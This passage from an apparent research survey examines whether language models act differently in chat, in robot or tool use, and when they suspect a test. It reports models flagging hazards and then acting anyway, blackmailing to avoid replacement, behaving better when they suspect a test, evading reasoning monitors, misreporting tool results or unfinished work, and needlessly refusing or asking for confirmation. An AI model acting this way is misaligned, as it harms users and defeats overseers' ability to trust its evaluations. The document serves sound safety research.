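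Every setting contains the necessary information, but the hazard is easier to notice in some than in others. In one kitchen task, a curtain hangs just above a candle that the robot has to light. The text states the curtain's height, but a model that receives an image has to estimate it. The six models lit the candle in 29 of 60 episodes in the first chat setting, 57 of 60 with an image and 14 of 60 in the text loop. With only eleven tasks, the step from description to image is the only single step whose effect is clearly different from zero.

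### Acting after noticing the hazard

In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. In one of these episodes, DeepSeek was instructed to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid. It noted in its reasoning that this would release chlorine gas, decided to "pour and then mention in the final report", and poured. This is the third of the four cases set out at the start, where a model notices the stakes but does not change its action.

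The 73% is an average of two quite different figures. Models had flagged the hazard in 90% of unsafe episodes in the first four settings but in only 55% in the loops, and in 32% of unsafe loop episodes their visible output never mentioned it. The measurement may explain part of this drop, because the classifier could read the whole answer in the first four settings but only the text before the unsafe action in the loops. The GPT models also rarely reveal their reasoning. Still, failure to notice the hazard probably accounts for more of the unsafe actions in the loops than the overall figure suggests.

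Social pressure explains another part of the rise in unsafe behaviour. Models that had first declined gave way to the operator in 10% of cases in chat and 22% in the loops, usually after a simple reassurance. After an operator insisted that a Salmonella culture could go in a fridge meant for reagents, DeepSeek wrote "Operator overrides" in its reasoning and put the culture there. But pushback doesn't explain the whole rise, because the unsafe rate still goes from 12% in the first four settings to 26% in the loops if we count only episodes in which a model followed the original instruction.

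When there was a safe way to do the task, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, the models also took it less often in the loops (29% of episodes) than in the first four settings (55%). The GPT models avoided nearly all unsafe actions, but in the loops they declined or asked a question in 84% of episodes that had a safe alternative. They also failed to complete 20% to 28% of harmless tasks in the loops, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid.

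### Did the models suspect a test?

Models might behave more safely when they suspect they are being tested. If chat questions look more like tests, this could make models safer in chat than in action. Alt had another model search the visible reasoning for such suspicion. It appeared in 19% of hazardous episodes in the first four settings and 6% in the loops. Most cases came from DeepSeek. Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries contained none, and too little of the GPT models' reasoning was visible to tell.

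DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Most of that difference arises because DeepSeek suspected a test most often in the first chat setting, where it was almost always safe anyway. If suspicion had made no difference within any setting, the mix of settings alone would have produced rates of about 28% and 37%. The mix of settings also accounts for most of the difference for Kimi and all of it for Qwen, so these data are only weak evidence that suspicion made the models safer.

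Stated suspicion can't explain DeepSeek's rise in unsafe behaviour from 2% to 80% either. Among episodes where it expressed no suspicion, at most two of 43 were unsafe in the first chat setting, compared with at least 56 of 78 with the simulated arm. The model may still have had suspicions it didn't write down, so experiments that change whether a model believes a scenario is real are a better test of suspicion's effect.

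### Closed-weight models in other robot tests

*SayDo* suggests that the leading closed-weight models have largely avoided the problem, but two other robot studies found large gaps in such models. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven closed-weight models on five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Telling them what the objects were didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none in its trials on a physical robot.

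Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, had GPT-6 Astra control a small physical arm. The instructions were to put a knife in a toy basket, vitamins in a children's snack bowl, and chocolate on a cat's platter. The model attempted the harmful action in all 15 trials and completed it in four. Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It said no all 15 times, and yes to all 15 harmless instructions.

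*SayDo* also tested GPT-6 Astra, which never acted unsafely with the simulated arm, even in a task based on Grover's knife. Several differences between the studies could explain this. The instruction in Grover's trials named the toy basket, while the one in *SayDo* was only to move the knife. In *SayDo*, the model gave commands such as "pick" and "place". In Grover's trials, it had to choose the position of every joint, and its reasoning reflected this, mentioning grasping in 95% of calls and the harm in 0.6%. The model could also speak to the operator in *SayDo*, whereas its only way to stop early in Grover's trials was a command meant for goals that "cannot be achieved".

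The model's answer may therefore depend less on whether it is acting than on the question it gets from the surrounding software. A model has more room to object when asked "Would you carry this out?" than when asked "What motion comes next?" *DelegationBench* (2026) found a similar drop when models had to act instead of judging an action shown to them. They were much less likely to ask first, although they always had a way to do so. However, the benchmark changed several things at once, so its results don't show which of them caused the drop. Grover didn't vary them separately either.

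### How much of the gap comes from the stakes?

These studies show that good behaviour in chat doesn't guarantee good behaviour in action, even when the model can recognise the harm. They don't isolate the effect of real stakes. Most of the tools and robots were simulated, so a bad action caused about as little real loss as a bad answer in chat. The tasks differed from chat in their format and in the consequences they implied.

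Giving a chat model tools changes its input a great deal, because the input now includes descriptions of the tools and the results of each call. A novelty detector trained only on chats could easily detect this change. The gap between chat and action is therefore nearly the opposite of the database example, where only the real loss changed.

One comparison in *SayDo* comes closer to changing only the consequences. *SayDo* told the model that it was the robot, instead of asking about an imagined one, which made the model responsible for the action but kept the format the same. The unsafe rate barely changed, from 14% to 13%. The larger increases came from changing the form of the input or output. This suggests that format matters more than implied responsibility, although a model that is only answering a question may well assume that no robot will actually move.

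Sun and colleagues compared simulated and physical robots using the same instructions and form of commands. Six models that set the position of the robot's gripper refused 19% of requests in simulation and 18% on the physical robot. Three models that set joint angles refused 31% in simulation and 41% on the physical robot. Physical consequences therefore made little difference for the first group and perhaps some for the second. But the possible harm in the laboratory was limited, since the "baby" beside the knife was a doll. We also can't tell from the comparison whether the models treated the simulated scene as real. A model that did would have had no reason to become more careful on the physical robot.

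## Do models behave differently when they believe the consequences are real?

Models often behave differently when they treat a situation as real, but not always in the same direction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often in runs where it stated that the scenario was real. In another experiment, models became less deceptive when researchers made the prompts look more like real use. Neither result shows how models respond to higher stakes, because whether a model believes a situation is real is separate from how dangerous it believes the situation to be.

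Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its reasoning, or probing its activations.

### Asking, reading and probing

The most direct method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. The leading models of the time reached an AUROC of about 83%, against an upper bound of about 92% for humans, according to Devbunova (2026) in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* But a model that answers correctly might not have considered the question unprompted. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that the question itself is a sign that the model is being tested.

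Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the model's reasoning and counting how often it mentions a test unprompted. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, up from 1% to 3% for earlier models. OpenAI also tracks a broader behaviour called metagaming, in which a model reasons about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario.

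These measures do differ between tests and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applied three of them to GPT-5.2: its ability to detect a test, its statements about being in an alignment test, and its metagaming. All three rates were similar on real and simulated user traffic, and much higher on traditional tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses stated awareness as a diagnostic for its own model but warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

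Researchers can use probes to look for awareness that a model doesn't state. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same task, but one presents it as real use, with phrases such as "You are talking to a real user", and the other as an evaluation. As with Gupta and colleagues' refusal direction, the probe's direction is the average difference in activations between the two versions. A higher score along that direction marks the prompt as more like real use. The team tested the probes on real user conversations and on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six open-weight models, which ranged from 7 to 49 billion parameters, the AUROC exceeded 70% at the best layer. Reporting the best layer probably inflates the result a little, since some layers did worse than chance.

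The models rarely put this distinction into words. A judge model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK prompts. The probe also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction could produce.

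It is also unclear what such probes detect. Devbunova trained a probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, then rewrote some of the chats as benchmark questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten chats as evaluations and missed every conversational prompt from an evaluation dataset. A second probe, trained on data that separated format from purpose, classified 7.2% of the rewritten chats as evaluations and caught all of the conversational prompts. But the prompts in that check came from the same four datasets as the training data, so the second probe may just have learned to recognise the datasets.

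Heidari and colleagues reduce this risk by using matched pairs to set the direction, but their test prompts still differ from real conversations in topic, style and length. For the database agent, a probe that responds to appearances has the same weakness as a novelty detector.

### Blackmail in scenarios the model called real

The best-known evidence that belief matters comes from Anthropic's study *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025). In its blackmail scenario, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers left the model only two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

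In a further version, the researchers instructed Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real before acting. It blackmailed the engineer in 55% of the runs where it concluded that it was deployed, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers these figures a bad sign for future evaluations. If the model misbehaves mainly when it concludes that it is not being tested, it will look safer than it is in any test it recognises.

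The gap is very large, but it is only a correlation. The comparison is based on what the model wrote in its reasoning, according to the passage Simon Willison quotes from the study. The researchers did not assign runs to "real" and "test" groups. Taking the story seriously might have led the model both to say it was real and to blackmail. The model could also have leaned towards refusing first and then described the scenario as a test. Both rates are well below the 96% in the main experiment, which suggests that the instruction to think about tests may also have changed the model's behaviour.

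### Less deception in prompts that look real

Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, changed the cues in 371 role-playing prompts in which a character has a reason to lie. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each prompt, and the team used a probe from Nguyen and colleagues' study to pick the one that scored as most like real use. They kept the original if no new version scored higher. Six models answered both sets, and judge models labelled each answer honest, deceptive or a refusal.

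Deceptive answers fell by about 25 percentage points on average, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13. Claude Opus 4.1's deceptive answers fell by 29 points, and honest answers replaced nearly all of them. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest drop, at 39 points, though the probe reads that model's activations and may have favoured rewrites that affect it most. GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour barely changed.

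These models appear to be more honest when a situation seems real, which is the opposite of the blackmail result, but the rewrites also changed the task. One original prompt casts the model as an employee who missed a deadline and wants to avoid blame. When the manager asks what happened, Claude plays the part and invents a software problem. In the rewritten version, a user who missed a deadline asks what to tell the manager, and Claude recommends honesty.

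An actor who lies on stage and then advises a friend to tell the truth has not become more honest. The rewrites also only modestly increased apparent realism, raising the share of prompts that the probe classified as real use from 14.8% to 26.4%. Most of the 25-point drop in deception therefore more likely came from the change of task than from a belief that the situation was real.

### What the model thinks the test is for

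Even when the task stays the same, there is no reason to expect suspicion of a test to affect every model in the same way. A model that suspects a test may try to give the answer the tester seems to want, which is probably good conduct in a blackmail scenario but may be a convincing performance in a role-play. In *SayDo*, the robot benchmark, suspicion of a test usually went with fewer unsafe actions, but in one case the model wrote that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and, Alt reports, then poured. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* also warns that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when real consequences seem absent.

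Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, tested this idea more directly. They gave Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests that often made it suspect a test, and collected 500 answers to each. The table shows how often the model refused, grouped by what its reasoning mentioned.

| Test mentioned in the reasoning | Refused |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Capability test, such as following complex instructions | 42.6% |
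| Safety test, such as resisting manipulation | 79.8% |
| Both kinds | 54.1% |
| Unspecified | 77.2% |

A model that suspects a test has a reason to comply if the test seems to check its skills, and to refuse if it seems to check its limits. To see whether the suspicion itself changes the response, Zhuang and Aranguri took reasoning that had not mentioned a test, inserted one sentence about a test and let the model continue. The model refused 48.8% of the time when the sentence described a test of its "ability to follow complex instructions", 58.7% when it mentioned only a test, and 70.7% when it described a test of its "ability to refuse".

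The two kinds of suspicion have opposite effects only when compared with this general suspicion of a test. Each was associated with more refusals than no suspicion. The sentence about refusing is also a fairly obvious hint, although a sentence about whether the model would generate harmful content produced nearly as many refusals, at 68.5%. The effect varied greatly between requests. Removing the 21 most influential of the 52 requests in this experiment shrank the gap between the first two sentences from 21.9 points to 4.6.

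This is a plausible explanation for the two earlier results, since a blackmail scenario resembles a safety test and a role-play resembles a test of acting ability. But neither study recorded which kind of test the models suspected, so the explanation is still a guess.

### Does removing the suspicion change the behaviour?

If awareness of a test makes a model behave well, reducing that awareness should make it behave worse. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, as a speaker explains in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The company suppressed some of the features in the model's activations that had become more prominent during alignment training. Suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content" reduced the model's statements about tests and increased its misaligned behaviour. This is better evidence of a causal link than the blackmail comparison, because the researchers made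 the change themselves. But the feature may also help the model notice fraud or manipulation in real use, so suppressing it could worsen behaviour for a different reason.

Experiments on the written reasoning give mixed results. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that statements about tests inflate measured safety in newer open-weight models, as Bharadwaj summarises. Zhuang and Aranguri report that the sentence about a test itself changed Kimi K2.5's behaviour. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found only limited effects when they inserted or removed such sentences in open-weight reasoning models, as Jonnalagadda (2026) notes.

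One reason for the disagreement may be that deleting a sentence doesn't delete whatever led the model to write it. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before it mentioned a test, the model mentioned the same kind of test again in 66% of continuations, usually within a few sentences. A model might also act on a cue that it never mentions. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints (labels for kinds of data) more often in test-like settings than in ordinary ones. They then suppressed every mention of a test that they could detect. The difference in type-hint use between the two settings was still 7 percentage points in their main model and 65 points in a smaller one. Because they had trained this difference into both models, the result shows that behaviour can depend on an unstated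 cue, but not how often this happens in ordinary models.

### Which features of a situation change conduct?

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, took a broader approach. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, they built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something that its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message or misclassifying a security alert. They varied 12 features of each workplace independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. For a given model and workplace, they assumed that the odds of unsanctioned behaviour follow this formula:

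odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here b sets the starting rate, and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the effect of feature i. An effect that doubles the odds raises a 5% rate to about 9.5% and a 50% rate to about 67%.

The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, making its goal conflict with the humans' goals, and adding instructions about avoiding misconduct or acting independently. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect on a particular model in a particular workplace, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Some of that behaviour may have been harmless. For instance, recent Claude models often failed to send a requested email because they stopped to ask the user for clarification.

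The feature closest to real consequences was "action efficacy", or whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its intended outcome. For example, a model might be able to hide a message recommending its own discontinuation when hiding it would make no difference. Efficacy should matter a great deal if models choose their actions mainly for their consequences, but its effect was small. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to prominent parts of the story than to outcomes. However, they described efficacy more subtly than goal conflicts, which sometimes took up several paragraphs, and they do not know whether the models understood it as intended.

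Some of the same features changed how often models mentioned a test. In the Claude 4.5 models, goal conflicts and threats to the model at most doubled the odds of such a remark, and action efficacy had an effect of similar size. An experiment that changes what an action can achieve may therefore also change whether the model thinks the situation is real.

### What developers report about their newest models

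Test awareness has already interfered with pre-release assessments. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that Anthropic's Mythos model showed test-aware behaviour with no sign of that awareness in its written reasoning.

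OpenAI's recent results are hard to interpret for the same reason. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the company built an evaluation to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This could be a real improvement, but an update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs of such awareness. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

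METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It argues that if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, evaluators will have to ask whether those models have learned to avoid detection, a question that traditional pre-release tests cannot settle.

### Real is not the same as high-stakes

The expected-loss rule shows how belief and stakes fit together. Let r be the probability, in the model's estimate, that the situation is real. If a wrong action in a test costs nothing, the model should pause when:

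r × p × L > c

In the live database example, p × L is $1,000 and a pause costs $5, so the model should pause whenever r is above 0.5%. Even a model that is 99% sure it is working on a test database should stop and ask, because the expected loss is still $10. Suspecting a test is therefore a poor reason to proceed with a severe and irreversible action. A model goes wrong when it decides that it is in a test and treats r as zero, because then no value of L can justify a pause.

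Raising the stakes can also lower r. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models, so a model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario looks. Under the rule, a hundredfold increase in L should make a model less cautious only if r falls more than a hundredfold. Real models may not follow the rule, so experimenters need to control both quantities.

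The main experiments differ in how well they do this:

| Comparison | Belief that the situation is real | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates | Differs, but only by the model's own statement | Same scenario |
| Xiong and colleagues' rewritten prompts | Researchers changed the cues | Probably changed, because playing a role became giving advice |
| Zhuang and Aranguri's inserted sentences | Researchers changed the kind of test suspected | Same request |
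| Järviniemi and colleagues' action efficacy | May have changed too | Changed whether the action would work, not how much harm it would do |
| Ji and colleagues' contained and production wording | May have changed too | Changed how far a mistake would spread and whether anyone could undo it |

Zhuang and Aranguri's inserted sentences come closest to changing only the model's belief, and Ji and colleagues' comparison to changing only the stakes. Ji and colleagues' agents acted almost equally often under both wordings, but some of them may have taken the word "production" as part of a test, so the result doesn't show that they ignored the stakes. The wording also changed the size of the harm and how reversible it was at the same time. A narrower test would keep the production setting in both versions and change only whether a working backup exists.

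## Can a test reproduce real stakes before deployment?

A test can reproduce much of what a model reads in deployment, but it can't reproduce the stakes, because a test has to be harmless. Developers test a new model to find out whether they can safely give it real power, so they can't give it that power during the test. A useful deployment does give the model real power, and an agent that can delete old records can also delete the wrong ones. A harmless test therefore differs from deployment in how much harm the model can do, which is the difference that matters most for safety. This is the argument behind the safe-to-dangerous shift. It applies to every test that stays harmless, but some cybersecurity tests have caused harm.

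Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it". In the expected-loss rule, p is the probability of a wrong action and L is the loss it would cause. A test measures p while L is close to zero, and developers then assume that p will stay about the same when L is large. That assumption is safe for most machines. Engineers can test a lift with weights in place of passengers because the lift responds only to the load. But a language model can respond to anything it reads, including signs of what its actions can do, so p may change when the stakes are real.

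The detection limit applies to the model too. If its inputs had the same distribution in a test as in deployment, it could not tell the two apart, just as no detector could tell Tuesday's deletion from Monday's. Evaluators try to make test inputs as close to deployment inputs as they can. But operators have good reason to tell an agent when a database is live, so that it takes more care. To test such an agent, evaluators have to tell it, falsely, that a test database is live, and make everything else it finds there consistent with that claim.

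### Measuring whether a model can tell

Evaluators need examples of both tests and deployment to learn how well a model tells them apart. An unreleased model has no deployment record, and releasing it to collect one would mean deploying it before the evaluation was finished. Evaluators can build a second test that imitates deployment, but that test has to be harmless too, so a model that can't tell the two tests apart might still recognise real deployment. Probes and counts of how often a model says it suspects a test have the same problem, because someone has to check them against real deployments.

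In practice, researchers use records of earlier deployments. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) contains 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. It reruns the tests on each model it studies but takes its real chats from existing collections and links that people contributed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* compares test runs by several Claude models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, with real coding sessions that all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such comparisons show whether a model can tell a test from past real use, but they don't cover uses that begin only after the model's release.

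### Emulated tools and more realistic scenarios

The simplest way to let an agent act without doing harm is to emulate its tools. Another language model reads each tool call and writes a reply that the real tool might have given, so a command to delete a table returns a confirmation without deleting anything. The emulator has to make up any details it wasn't given, and these may be inconsistent or too convenient.

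Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, builds whole scenarios this way. An auditor model starts from a short description of a situation, writes the tested model's instructions, plays the user and invents the tools' replies. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible actions. The team also edited the situations by hand, adding specific names and places and making opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious.

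On Claude models, the two changes together cut the rate at which models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%. The edits alone cut it by 21.7% and the classifier alone by 37.2%. A model that had mentioned a test in 20% of transcripts would now do so in about 10.5%. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall as well but had no concrete evidence of how much. With the added realism, several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, probably because some of them overlooked opportunities that were now surrounded by mundane material. A good score may therefore mean only that the model didn't notice an opportunity to misbehave.

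A model can recognise a test from flaws in the simulated environment or from the task itself. The UK AI Security Institute removed many of the environmental cues by closely copying Claude Code's tools and instructions. On ordinary coding tasks, most models then did worse than chance at telling test runs from real sessions, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still tell they were being tested when a scenario gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. In their reasoning, they often cited the high stakes, which evaluators can't remove without changing what they are testing.

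*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) shows the same limit. A judge model sees one test transcript and one real transcript and tries to pick out the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks wrongly, so 50% would mean it is guessing. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in coding scenarios that tempt a model to cheat. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the same materials left the rate near zero. Rewriting that scenario raised the rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

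Judges also mistake real transcripts for tests. When Kissane and colleagues paired real transcripts with each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests. If models suspect a test whenever the stakes are high, they will also suspect one in some real emergencies. The UK institute argues that evaluators can tolerate this as long as tests and deployment contain the same tasks, because the suspicion would then arise about equally in both. That seems right, but the argument doesn't cover high-stakes tasks that haven't yet come up in deployment.

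Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each action. A copy of the tested model criticised the drafts and chose the one most like real use. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The team also used Dish, an add-on that Anthropic offers for Petri, to run coding agents inside the software that surrounds them in real use. To remove cues from the task, they began audits with the first message of a real coding session and compared each audit with that session. The best single method still had a win rate below 20% for both Claude models.

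Realism also changed what the models did wrong. Much of GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour in the original audits came from drastic acts such as emailing a regulator, and these became rarer in the more realistic audits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went along more often with harm embedded in routine work. During long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't or skipped an approval step. Opus 4.8's failures are closer to an accidental deletion than emailing a regulator is, and they were less able to show up in the less realistic audits.

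### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids inventing scenarios by replaying old ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes the procedure:

1. Sample messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to and including the sampled user message, and delete everything after it.
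3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use a grader model to count known kinds.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

If X is the new model, Y the old one and c a kind of misbehaviour, the forecast for X is the share of its replayed replies that the grader labels c:

forecast rate = r_c(X → Y), observed rate = r_c(X)

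OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It measures error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies.

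| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

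The forecast predicted the threefold rise in false statements about tools. But it also predicted that "calculator hacking", in the last row, would become rarer. It became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The first was its usual safety tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. In 13 cases across the releases, the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the usual tests in seven. The second alternative was to assume that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Replay did better than this assumption in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall, although it did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The forecasts are therefore most useful when a new model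 behaves differently from the old one, which developers can't know in advance.

The GPT-5.4 test was also a little less strict than a forecast made before release. The team registered its predictions in March 2026, then improved the procedure and revised the predictions in April, after GPT-5.4 had come out. No one on the team had looked at the outcomes before the revision.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any gap between those replies and the real ones had to come from the replay software, because the users and the model were the same. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make the forecasts much more accurate.

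Replayed chats are also hard to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of runs from each traditional test. The conversation is real up to the last message and the user never sees the new reply, so the test can be harmless without looking different. For a single chat reply, the method therefore comes close to the ideal of identical inputs.

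### Testing with public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations with each of five OpenAI models. In 95% of cases, the forecast was within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main study's comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

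Public data is thus good enough to tell common failures from rare ones. It also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. But two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times larger than for other kinds.

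### Long tasks with tools

The ChatGPT forecasts cover one reply at a time and leave out OpenAI's coding agent, its business customers and other companies' software that uses its models. Agents are harder to replay because each tool call depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by improving the emulator. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent running on GPT-5.4. The model that emulated the tools could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only versions of network services. A GPT-5.4 judge then compared a real ending with a simulated one. Without the extra materials, the judge mistook the simulated ending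 for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost exactly what chance would produce.

This makes routine coding sessions much more reproducible. However, the emulator ran on GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge might notice differences that this one missed. The original session is also less useful when the new model acts very differently from the old one. For example, if the old model never tried to delete a database, its session contains no record of how the real system would have responded.

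### Stakes that no earlier deployment had

A replay can reveal only failures that occur in the situations it samples. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Even a large sample may include few high-stakes actions. Suppose a company replays a million agent turns and 1% of them involve commands on a live database. If the new model makes no mistakes on those 10,000 commands, the company can be 95% confident that the model's error rate on such commands is below about 0.03%. If each mistake would lose $1,000,000, the expected loss could still be as high as $300 per command, far more than the $5 cost of a pause. The sample also contains no cases of a model using a power that no earlier model had. The paper therefore warns against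 treating its results as evidence about sudden changes in what models can do.

Evaluators can oversample dangerous situations or invent new ones, but that brings back the problems of making a test realistic. The situations with the highest stakes may generally be the hardest to reproduce convincingly.

### Asking human experts

One proposal is to have a team of human experts, helped by AI, explore both a test environment and a working system with real tools and internet access, then say which is which. The working system can be one where real harm is possible, because companies already trust people with systems that would be unsafe to give an untrusted model. If the experts can't tell the two apart, a model of roughly human ability probably can't either.

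Language models can pick up patterns in text that people miss, so the proposal adds a classifier trained on labelled records of what the experts did and saw. Even then, the method may not show how a model would explore an environment if it could use those patterns along the way. It is also expensive, provides little evidence about models well beyond human ability, and covers only the kinds of environment that the experts visit.

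Human comparisons have so far been much simpler. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Needham and colleagues had two people classify transcripts as a benchmark for the models. The two reviewers read finished transcripts and couldn't investigate anything, but they still did well, so many of those tests were probably easy to recognise.

### What tests can establish if models are not adversarial

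Most failures that developers want to find don't involve a model trying to deceive its evaluators, and tests can be useful for finding them. A model that is bad at reporting failed tool calls will probably misreport them in both tests and deployment. Kissane and colleagues found that making coding scenarios more realistic didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Ahlqvist and colleagues think current models rarely game evaluations. The worst behaviour they found was more concerning when they spent their extra computing power on longer audits rather than more realistic ones.

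This reply is persuasive for ordinary errors, but a model can behave differently in a test without planning to deceive anyone. It may have learned to be careful in situations that look like safety tests, as experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features suggest. It is therefore still worth making tests realistic.

A failure in an artificial test scenario is still useful evidence, because developers can study it and try to fix it. Anthropic continues to find concerning behaviour by simulating deployments in which an agent's mistakes would be harmful. A clean result is harder to interpret. It supports an estimate of p for tasks like those in the test, and it can help developers compare models.

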